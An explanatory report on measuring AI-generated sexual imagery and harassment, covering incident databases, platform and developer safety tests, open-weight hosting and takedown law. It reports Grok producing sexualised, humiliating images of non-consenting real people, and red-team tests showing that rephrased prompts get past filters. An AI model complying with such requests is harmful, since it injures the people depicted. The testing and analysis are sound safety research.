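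The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software. A September 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes four main steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. Language models sort each group into incidents, where harm has happened, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated news. They then check the individual articles, and the most common label wins.
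3. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels, such as the type of harm, from three of the articles.
4. A program finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describe the same event.

For the last step, the program turns each summary into a list of numbers and compares their directions:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more. A high score only makes two summaries candidates for merging, and the model can still keep them separate.

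The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, which is a serious problem for any story that lasts weeks.

### The Grok images in both databases

By 1 December 2026, editors at the AI Incident Database had filed 29 articles about Grok's sexualised images under *Incident 1329*, including the Reuters report on Julie Yukari. The OECD's monitor had at least nine records of the same episode, starting with *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Sexually Abusive and Offensive Content, Prompting Public Outcry* (2026).

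| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the episode | One main record with 29 articles | At least nine |
| Dates on the records | 25 December 2025 | 2 January to 10 February 2026 |
| Number of images | Not given | 3 million, in two records |
| Field for coordination | None | None |

The four-day limit probably explains most of the OECD's duplicates, since each new ban or investigation brought another round of articles. It does not explain why there are two separate records with the same date, 23 January, and the same estimate of 3 million images. The program that combines similar events should have merged them.

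Both records also overstate the Center for Countering Digital Hate's findings. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) calls them all deepfakes, but the Center's study established neither claim.

The AI Incident Database also counts part of the episode twice, but deliberately. Renee Good, whom a federal agent killed in Minneapolis, is among the victims in Incident 1329 and also has a separate record that contains one article. The separate record follows the editors' rule on campaigns and helps anyone searching for her case, but it inflates a simple count of records.

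Incident 1329 omits much of the information needed to study harassment. It lists xAI, X and Grok as the system's deployers but not the users who typed the requests, even though the guide allows editors to list users. It names Good and the British politician Jess Asato as victims, but not Yukari or Ashley St. Clair, a writer who sued xAI over Grok's images of her. It also does not count the accounts involved. A reader could not tell from the record alone whether a woman had faced one request, many copycats or an organised raid.

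### Where coordination appears

When a record mentions coordination, an editor or a language model has usually added the mention. In November 2025, somebody sent former neighbours of Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong democracy activist exiled in Britain, letters containing apparently AI-generated sexual images of her. Similar material about other exiles reached people in Australia. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1301* (2025) calls this a "transnational harassment campaign" in its title and lists an "unidentified harassment campaign" among the AI system's users.

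This record contains more than most, but it still only describes what the letters looked like. The senders are unknown, so it is uncertain how many people took part or whether a government directed them. The case also shows a limit of distribution-level defences, since social networks cannot remove letters delivered to neighbours' homes.

The AI Incident Database uses a program to add category labels to its editors' work, partly because the number of incidents could grow quickly and partly so that it can re-sort older records under a new scheme. The program put the letters about Lau under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but put the similar case of the Grok images under exposure to toxic content. Anyone who used only one of these labels to find synthetic NCII would miss the other case.

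The OECD labels cases by characteristics such as industry, type of harm and the people affected. OECD's *Deepfake Influencer Photos Fuel Pro-Trump Misinformation Campaign on X* describes at least 16 coordinated accounts that used stolen photos of European influencers. The coordination appears in the summary and in the explanation for counting the case, but not in any of the labels. The explanation refers vaguely to "AI systems or algorithmic methods", so it is weak evidence that an image model was important.

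A search for "harass" in any form finds only three of the 209 titles that the AI Incident Database added from August 2025 to January 2026. One of these, listed in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), concerns false images that Grok made when people tried to unmask the agent in the Minneapolis shooting. The images reportedly led people to misidentify and harass someone else. These images may have helped people choose a target, whereas in most other cases people had already chosen one.

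None of the 209 titles mentions Collective Shout, although its staff received some of the best-documented abuse of 2025. The case could be listed under a broad title, or editors could have added it later. Either way, a researcher looking for coordinated harassment could easily miss it.

### What the current totals contain

The AI Incident Database had assigned incident number 1783 by late 2026. It added 148 records from May to July 2026. Atherton's roundup for those months puts 12 of them under synthetic sexual abuse and intimate-image harms and another 27 under scams and impersonation. The roundup has no separate group for harassment. The titles of records in earlier batches allow a rough comparison.

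| Months when editors added the records | New records | Records of synthetic sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 5, judging by titles |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 13, judging by titles |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 12, by the editors' grouping |

"Deepfake" is a much broader label. It appears in some form in 38 of the 108 titles from November to January, but most of those titles are about investment scams and other impersonation. The number of deepfake incidents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of sexual fakes, and a worse estimate of the amount of harassment.

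Each record adds one to an incident database's total, however much harm it covers. One record concerns sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, while another concerns a nude image of one student in Texas. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1198* covers hundreds of violent and hateful texts about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, many of which users generated by prompting Grok.

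The OECD's total is larger and less stable. A mid-September 2026 copy of *AIM*, the monitor's public list, showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Another copy, whose newest entry was dated two days later, showed about 17,048. The OECD may have merged or reclassified older records in between. The total also includes warnings, such as a Chinese minister's speech about AI and espionage, so it is not a count of harmful events.

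*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to classify misuse, analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It grouped them by tactic and examined motives and how people used image, text, audio and video models. The scheme is still useful, but the cases predate Grok's one-click editing by more than a year. The OECD's monitor records between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day, depending on which of its published averages is right, so it would reach 200 in one to three weeks. The difference mostly reflects how the two projects collect cases, rather than equally rapid growth in misuse.

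A later OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares are a better guide to what journalists cover than to how many people face abuse, because one theme's share can fall when newspapers write more about another, such as cyberattacks.

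### What platforms and developers publish

In their transparency reports, platforms count the content and accounts they act on. Meta publishes figures for bullying and harassment on Facebook and Instagram, including an estimate of how often people see such posts. TikTok breaks down removed videos by rule, and Discord reports the accounts and servers it removes. X and Reddit have reported harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery under separate headings. Because these headings classify content by type of abuse, a hand-edited nude and an AI-generated one can go into the same total. TikTok has a rule on AI-generated content, but a fake nude may break several rules, and a moderator could record it under a different one.

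Coordination is just as hard to find in these reports. Reddit has used the term "community interference" for behaviour such as brigading, but has grouped it with spam and vote cheating. Meta and TikTok report on networks of fake accounts, mostly ones that run influence campaigns, so a crowd of real people attacking one woman would not normally be included.

The EU's standard reporting categories, in use since July 2025, are more helpful on AI. The cyber violence category has separate entries for harassment and for deepfake material shared without the consent of the person shown. If platforms used these entries consistently, readers could separate synthetic NCII from other abuse. But a fake nude that a moderator removes under a general nudity rule might not be counted under the deepfake entry, and neither entry shows whether the abuse came from one person or many.

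AI developers mainly publish case studies of misuse they have found and accounts they have banned. Some of these disclosures have reached the AI Incident Database, including extortion and ransomware cases that Anthropic reported in August 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). Such reports cover only the misuse that a developer caught and chose to describe, and they tend to focus on crime and state influence rather than the harassment of private people.

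A developer that runs its own model can see every request, so it could publish a rate. OpenAI did this for a different problem in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. xAI could publish a similar figure for requests to sexualise real people. Nobody can calculate such a figure for open-weight models, which were used to make most of the fakes in the 4chan study, because no one sees all the requests.

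The number of refused requests would be less useful alone, because it can be almost the same whether or not the safeguards worked. If 100 people each try once and give up, the developer records 100 refusals and no abusive images. If one person tries 100 times and succeeds on the last attempt, it records 99 refusals and one abusive image.

### Why a count can rise without more abuse

For a platform, a simple model of a published count is

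count = abusive posts × share that the platform finds and removes

Suppose users make 10,000 abusive posts in one year and the platform removes 20% of them, or 2,000. The next year, users make 8,000 and the platform removes 40%, or 3,200. The published count of removals rises by 60% even though abuse falls by 20%. Outsiders who see only the removal counts cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

Mistaken bans can also inflate enforcement counts. In July 2026, Discord's automated system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Unless Discord removed those bans from its statistics, they would look like successful enforcement. Complaint counts are no more reliable, because harassers who use mass reporting file false complaints.

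Incident databases depend on the attention of editors and journalists, much as platform reports depend on detection. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 on political influence. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but Atherton had searched its local press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

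New laws also lead to new records. Two of the 12 records in the sexual-abuse group are American prosecutions under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing NCII. Prosecutors could not have brought those charges two years earlier for the same acts, and there might have been no court case for a newspaper to report.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to get more attention. Because that share is measured against news coverage, it doesn't show how common the abuse is. To estimate that, researchers would need a reasonably complete count of the abuse, divided by the number of people at risk or the number of images posted. Meta's estimate of how often people see harassment comes closest because it divides by all views, but it covers every kind of bullying. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative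 safety rates without a defensible denominator.

### Who is missing

Private individuals appear in the AI Incident Database. Of the 13 records of sexual images from November to January, eight involve schools or their students. The database covers these cases fairly well because parents complain, the school or the police respond, and a local newspaper reports it.

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1592*, a teenager impersonated a Welsh teenager for nearly four years. The fake accounts used the victim's photographs and, later, AI-generated images of her. Because the campaign began without generated images, the case is better evidence that a model added to existing abuse than that it caused the abuse.

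Editors also leave out details to protect victims. In one record, a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of sexual images from a childhood photo. The editor used the date of a newspaper article because a more exact chronology could have helped people identify her. This is sensible, but it prevents researchers from dating the abuse precisely or easily connecting it with other sources.

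Atherton and McGregor expect incident records to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 paper on the editors' experience, concludes that uncertainty in such records is unavoidable. Better editing cannot add attacks that nobody reported. For example, a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake of her at work would probably appear in neither database unless she went to court or to a newspaper.

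## Tests of refusals and filters inside the models

Incident databases and removal counts describe abuse after it has happened. The developer of a hosted model can stop some of it earlier, at six points:

1. Training data. The developer removes sexual pictures before training, so the model draws such scenes badly or not at all.
2. Trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline an abusive request or to turn it into a harmless one.
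3. Prompt filter. A separate program reads the user's text before the image model starts work.
4. Check of the uploaded photo. A program examines the picture the user wants to change, and may compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images.
5. Check of the finished picture. A program examines the result before the user sees it.
6. Account ban. The developer shuts out people who keep trying.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses versions of all six and describes them in system cards, which it publishes to explain the tests and safeguards for each new model. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company also examines the uploaded photo and the text together to catch malicious edits. A colleague's holiday photo and a request for a smaller outfit might each pass if checked separately. The card mentions suspending accounts only in its section on biological risks, so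 it is unclear how readily OpenAI bans people for harassment.

### What each check catches

An earlier card, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, reports how well two checks worked separately and together. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and had the model generate 3,112 images. A grading program judged that 685 broke OpenAI's rules. The prompt filter caught 77.2% of those, the image check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%.

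If the two checks failed independently, the share that both missed would be

(1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) = 0.029

or about 20 of the 685 images. In fact both missed 27. The checks therefore have mostly different blind spots, and using both is much safer than using either.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image. The company had trained this mode to turn abusive requests into harmless ones, and only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. But the two checks caught only 87.5% of the rule-breaking images from the thinking mode, perhaps because the remaining violations were less obvious. In both modes, just under 1% of attempts produced a rule-breaking image that would have reached the user.

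### OpenAI's figures by type of image

The September card for Images 2.5 breaks the results down by type. These figures are for Sunburst, one of the two versions OpenAI tested, with the failure rate of Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
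| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

None of these rows measures harassment or sexual images of real people. The sexual row does not separate real people from invented ones, and the card does not define "abuse". OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious figures and attempts to trick the model. The card therefore does not show how often ChatGPT would undress a photo of a classmate.

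The apparent improvement on sexual images is also based on very few failures. The percentages in that row are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts for the new model and four for the old one. With one failure in 193, the true rate for such prompts could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the share of forbidden pictures shown were statistically significant.

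Failure rates also depend on the test. OpenAI reported a failure rate for Images 2.0 of 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September, presumably because it had changed the prompts or the grading. The company warns that its prompts are deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use.

Even a low failure rate can let through many images at OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. OpenAI has not published the share of requests that are for sexual pictures of real people. If it were, for illustration, one in 10,000, that would be 400,000 requests a week, and a failure rate of 0.52% would let through about 2,000 pictures.

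### Tests by reporters and campaign groups

In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another to Grok and asked plainly for sexual or humiliating versions, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, just after X had announced new limits. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person pictured was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade that person.

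Two weeks later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The drop in compliance from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Of the 24 requests that failed across both rounds, only seven produced a message calling them inappropriate. Others got no response, an error message or a picture of someone else, so some of the failures may not have been refusals.

The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, which shows that these requests were not difficult to recognise. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their figures do not cover the most explicit fakes.

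The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested video generators between August and October 2025 for its report *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Its analysts wrote 50 prompts that used hateful stereotypes, extremist symbols or coded references to mass shootings.

| Service | Tester | Prompts | Refused or failed |
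|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, mid-January 2026 | Reuters | 55 | 10 (18%) |
| Grok, late January 2026 | Reuters | 43 | 14 (33%) |
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | ADL | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Google's Veo 3 | ADL | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Hedra's Character-3 | ADL | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| OpenAI's Sora 1 | ADL | 50 | 0 |

OpenAI's two video models differed widely, and the older one was still available when the newer one came out. Part of the improvement may be specific to this test, because the group had shared several of its prompts with OpenAI earlier in the year, and Sora 2 then refused them. The figures have probably changed again with newer versions. The same group later ranked Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026).

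Earlier tests focused on elections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) found that a single test of this kind can go out of date within a week. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, they turned 200 news headlines about American politicians into 400 prompts and sent all of them to three services every week for 18 weeks.

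OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15% overall, and StarryAI blocked none. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, then blocked about 64% of requests until two weeks after the vote, when it relaxed its filtering again. It had announced no change of policy. When either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a prompt, the other also blocked it only about 10% of the time.

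Wording also made a large difference. Greene and colleagues sent each prompt in two versions with the same meaning. When OpenAI blocked one version, it blocked the other only 25% of the time, not much more than the 17% expected if the two decisions were unrelated. A user who was refused could often have succeeded by rephrasing, without any knowledge of filters. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to repeat a test before trusting it.

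### One request at a time

Filters check requests one at a time, so they can miss a campaign spread across many accounts. This is often unimportant for sexual fakes, because a single request contains enough reason to refuse it. It matters more for milder material, such as when sixty people each request one unflattering caricature of the same local councillor. The councillor receives sixty caricatures, although no single request deserves a refusal.

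A crowd also gets more attempts. Suppose 100 people each make one request that has a 0.52% chance of getting through, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0052)¹⁰⁰ = 0.41

Once one member of a group gets a picture past a model's safeguards, everyone else can copy it, as happened with the fakes of Taylor Swift. A failure rate that looks negligible for one abuser is therefore much less reassuring for a group.

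However, a developer could compare perceptual hashes of uploaded photos across requests and notice that dozens of accounts had uploaded the same one in a day. This would be even easier on X, because requests about one woman would often appear together under her own photo. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images around New Year 2026 and found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts.

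An alarm that compares uploads across accounts would also go off for every popular news photo, so someone would have to review the cases. It would require keeping records of pictures that people believed were private. But the developer has the necessary data, and whether to use it this way is a choice about monitoring.

### Edits that add up

The Delft study found that many of the changes X users requested from Grok looked innocent on their own. A program that reads only the latest instruction can miss where a series of edits is heading. The check of the finished picture partly solves this, because it examines the result regardless of how many edits produced it. In OpenAI's April test, that check caught 129 forbidden images that the prompt filter had missed.

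A filter is less useful when no single result is forbidden. OpenAI's combined check of photo and text could help in such cases, since comparing the original with the result shows how much the edit changed. This works only while the service still has the original.

In one Reuters exchange with Grok, a reporter asked for a picture of a shy male colleague in a bikini, to pass around the office as a joke, and then for more humiliating poses. The reporter added that the man had been abused as a child, and later that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept making the pictures. Better tracking of small edits would not have helped, because the first request already indicated that the man had not consented and that the pictures were meant to humiliate him.

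### Pictures that are harmless until someone uses them

Nudity filters would not catch edits like those of #DignifAI, which added clothes. Unlike the Reuters reporters, most abusers don't explain their plans, and a request to put a longer dress on a woman in a photo usually doesn't show whether the user is a tailor, a friend or someone about to shame her.

In OpenAI's tests with hateful prompts, the model produced a picture that the grader considered safe in 87.7% of cases, but the grader judged the picture without the caption that might later make it hateful. The video tests had a similar problem with allusions. Sora 2 refused to show a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, but it showed a visibly Jewish man operating a weather machine, an allusion that a filter can't detect without information about the conspiracy theory behind it.

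Another example is fake newspaper pages, which harassers used against the staff of Collective Shout. In December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. A developer could refuse to imitate real newspapers, which would somewhat hinder satirists and teachers, but would find it harder to check whether an accusation against an unknown private person is true.

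Missing information is the hardest objection to relying on refusals to address with better filters. The information is often about the target and the audience, and the developer may never have it.

### Open-weight models and the sites that host them

Refusals do not apply to open-weight models that users run on their own computers. Such models produced most of the fakes on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied.

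Greene and colleagues argued that the average internet user lacks the knowledge or hardware to adapt and run such a model. That barrier is weaker now that some websites run the models for users. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, lets people use them in a web browser through a feature called Spaces. In June 2026, researchers asked the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of nine complied after one plain request, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

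Nine models and one test picture are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but the models were among the tools a visitor would see first. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the finding when it wrote to question what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

Hosting sites can therefore address part of the open-weight problem, because a site that runs a model for its visitors can check uploads and finished pictures, whoever trained the model. AI Forensics has since built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images, and Hugging Face could presumably do the same. When Transformer asked the company about models for sexual deepfakes of celebrities for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and invited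 people to report it.

### Casual abusers and the effect of defaults

The usual reply to these objections is that a refusal does not have to stop everyone. Many people will ask for a cruel picture if it takes ten seconds but will not install software, pay a nudify site or flatter a stranger on 4chan. On this view, the default behavior of the most popular services matters far more than whether a determined person can get around it.

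The Grok episode is fairly strong evidence for this. Nudify sites and open-weight models were already available in November 2025. Yet when X gave its users an image editor with weak limits, the number of non-consensual images surpassed the collections on other deepfake sites within days, according to an analysis by The New York Times. AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough, with no need to get around any safeguard. The Independent reported that Grok's public account stopped producing images on the same scale after the January restrictions. A large share of these users had apparently not been making such pictures elsewhere, or had made far fewer.

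Other possible reasons for the surge are that Grok was a novelty, that people copied one another, and that part of the appeal was posting the picture under the woman's own photo, which a private tool would not have offered. These explanations mostly support the argument for restricting Grok, since they suggest that many users would not have found another tool an adequate substitute.

Even organised groups value convenience. Greene and colleagues note that Russian and Iranian influence operations used OpenAI's tools, although a state could presumably run its own models.

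A simple formula shows what a refusal achieves after displacement:

net reduction = share blocked × (1 − share displaced)

The share blocked is the proportion of attempts that the service stops. The share displaced is the proportion of those blocked attempts that end in an image made elsewhere. If a service blocks 90% of attempts and half of those end in an image made elsewhere, the net reduction is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or 45%. The figures here and in the table are illustrative.

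| Users | Blocked | Displaced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Mostly casual | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Mostly committed | 60% | 95% | 3% |

The same filter can therefore look very effective on X and almost useless on a forum of enthusiasts. If casual users made four fifths of all attempts, the overall reduction in this example would be about 65%.

With 90% blocked and 50% displaced, the formula gives a net reduction of 45%. Raising the share blocked to 99% increases the reduction to 49.5%, while cutting displacement to 40% instead increases it to 54%. Once a popular service has decent filters, closing the easiest alternatives may achieve more than perfecting those filters, provided that somebody can close them.

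Counting images leaves out some of the effect. A user who moves to an unrestricted model may make a more explicit picture than the one the first service refused, but a user who needs two days to find another tool may be too late for the news story that set off the campaign. A crowd may also need only one picture made elsewhere to harass someone, so a 45% fall in images does not imply a 45% fall in harm to any particular target.

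### What refusing too much costs

Stricter filters also block harmless requests. If 1,000 of every million requests are abusive, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest stops 950 abusive requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking 1% would mean about 40 million refusals a week. These error rates are invented because OpenAI's cards do not include how many harmless requests the filters blocked.

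Rules about real people affect satire most, since it usually depends on the audience recognising the person. In 2024, OpenAI's system rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts contained the politician's name. A request for the Minnesota governor Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a Caucasian male politician". In the weeks around the election, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests featuring candidates on the presidential tickets. That probably prevented some deceptive fakes, but it also prevented caricatures when they were most useful to voters. OpenAI's September 2026 card lists religious satire among the things its filters should guard against, although such satire has a long history and is legal in many countries.

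Filters can also obstruct reporting on abuse. Of the 400 prompts in the 2024 audit, only three were refused every week. Stability AI blocked two of these, both based on headlines about politicians that mentioned sex or sexual harassment. The filter may have reacted to those words, which a journalist illustrating a story on harassment could hardly avoid. Artists who work with nudity have a similar problem, especially if they use photos of themselves or of consenting models, because the service cannot easily verify consent.

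An exemption for public figures would not solve this. The Delft study counted a picture of Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume as a sexualised image, though many people would call it satire. A rule that allowed the picture because Trump is a politician could also allow the fakes of Jess Asato, the British politician whom Grok users targeted.

Refusals block more legitimate work for some kinds of image than for others, enough to justify different rules. Refusing to undress people in uploaded photos prevents a great deal of abuse and rarely interferes with journalism or satire. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused such requests in the Reuters test and remained useful for ordinary editing. Refusing every unflattering picture of a recognisable person would block far more legitimate work, and a harasser could often do the same damage with an unedited photo and a caption.

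## Studies of removal, detection and law where images spread

In 2024, a target's chances of getting X to remove a fake nude of her seem to have depended on which reporting form she used. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X. X removed all 25 they reported as copyright infringement and none of the 25 they reported as non-consensual nudity.

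### Fifty fake nudes on X

The pictures showed five women who do not exist. The researchers first ran the pictures through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the women did not resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures with hashtags such as "#porn". Other accounts, posing as the women, then reported each post separately, saying they had not consented to it and wanted it removed immediately.

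The copyright reports took about 13 to 25 hours to work, and X temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted those pictures. Three weeks after the nudity reports, X had not answered them or acted against the other five accounts.

X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, because all the reported copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. The experiment is therefore closer to ten decisions than to 50, though five removals against none is still unlikely to be chance. The test may also have understated how well the nudity form works for real targets. The form required official identification, which an invented woman does not have, and the posts averaged only about eight views, so moderators may have given them low priority. But the following year X rejected a report of a sexual fake from Caitlin Roper of Collective Shout, a real woman under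 heavy attack.

Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a working form for reporting nude images. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have a claim if a harasser altered her selfie, but not if he altered a picture someone else took. Complainants must also give their full name and street address. X passes these on to the person who posted the picture, so a woman facing a coordinated campaign would be giving her harassers what they need to doxx her.

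Copyright law does not work this well everywhere. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of pirated video on Telegram, put the median share of reported posts that Telegram removed at 31.4% for one group of publishers and 12.7% for another. These figures leave out channels where Telegram had confirmed removals, so the overall rate was probably higher. Still, a legal duty apparently gets content removed only if the platform expects consequences for ignoring it.

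### The 48-hour duty

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to offer a way to report nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic, and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty applies broadly to sites and apps that host users' content, and breaches can cost $53,088 each, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

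*Indicator*, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline. Its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that all but Apple had some way to file a report by 19 May. Some were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, so a target who did not use the site would have to create one.

That test shows that the forms exist, but not that platforms act on them. There seems to be no published repeat of the 2024 audit, so outsiders do not know whether X's nudity form now works. A repeat would be harder to design because the law protects real, identifiable people, and the women in the original test were invented.

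Enforcement has been cautious so far. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened a complaints site when the removal duty began (FTC, 2026). It had already written to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the law. The FTC says it then warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking it. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people whose requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours. The FTC does not appear to have announced any lawsuit or fine under the duty by early December.

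The warnings to nudify sites were about their lack of a removal process, not the service they sell. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that federal law makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of an adult, but not to create or possess it. A nudify site could in theory add a complaints form and keep selling the same service.

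Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act more forcefully. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The domain seizure was the first under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site. The operation stopped publication at those addresses, but it is unclear where the site's users went.

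The duty also covers only intimate images. It would not have helped the staff of Collective Shout with the fake headlines or the fake pictures of them being murdered, or the women whose photos #DignifAI users edited to show them in longer skirts.

European law has a wider scope. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must let anyone report content they consider illegal and give priority to "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. How well this works is unclear. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the platforms' own reports with the EU's public database and found that the number of actions taken after such notices often differed by a factor of ten or more.

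### How many views come before removal

A picture can do most of its damage before a deadline runs out. Suppose half of a post's remaining views come every h hours. The share of its eventual views that people have already made after t hours is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

If h is 24, a post removed after 48 hours has had 75% of the views it would otherwise get, while one removed after an hour has had about 3%. These percentages depend heavily on h.

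| Half of remaining views come every | Removal after 1 hour | After 25 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 51% | 75% |
| 72 hours | 1% | 21% | 37% |

No measured half-life (h) for synthetic NCII seems to be available. Li and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17, but the time to a peak is not a half-life. A post can also get a second wave of views when a large account shares it.

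The legal deadline runs from when the platform receives a valid request, not from when the image is posted. If the target takes a day to find the picture and the platform uses its full 48 hours, the post will have been up for 72 hours and, if h is 24 hours, will have had 87.5% of its views. The most popular fake of Taylor Swift drew about 45 million views on X in roughly 17 hours, and the 48-hour deadline would have let X leave it up for much longer.

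Late removal still has some value, because a picture left online for years can turn up when an employer or a new partner searches for the target's name, and each copy removed is one fewer for harassers to repost. But a crowd reacting to the day's news will usually have finished harassing the target before the removal deadline.

### Sharing fingerprints of known pictures

In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that when X removed a picture, it left up identical copies, even on the same account. A target who has to report every copy will always be behind the people posting them. Hash-sharing schemes are meant to solve this problem.

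The best-known scheme for adults is StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL. The person in the picture selects it on her own phone or computer, which calculates the picture's fingerprint, so the picture stays private, as the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* explains. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can compare it with what users upload. The scheme works only on platforms that take part, and persuading more to join was one of SWGfL's priorities for 2026.

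Child abuse material has a separate system. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. British children can report sexual images of themselves through the foundation's Report Remove service. Analysts acted on 221 reports of suspected fakes in 2025 and 268 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The suspected fakes could have been made with any kind of editing, not only AI.

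StopNCII is less useful against fakes than against leaked photos. A woman usually has a copy of a private photo she sent to a partner and can register it before he posts it, but she cannot register a fake until she finds it.

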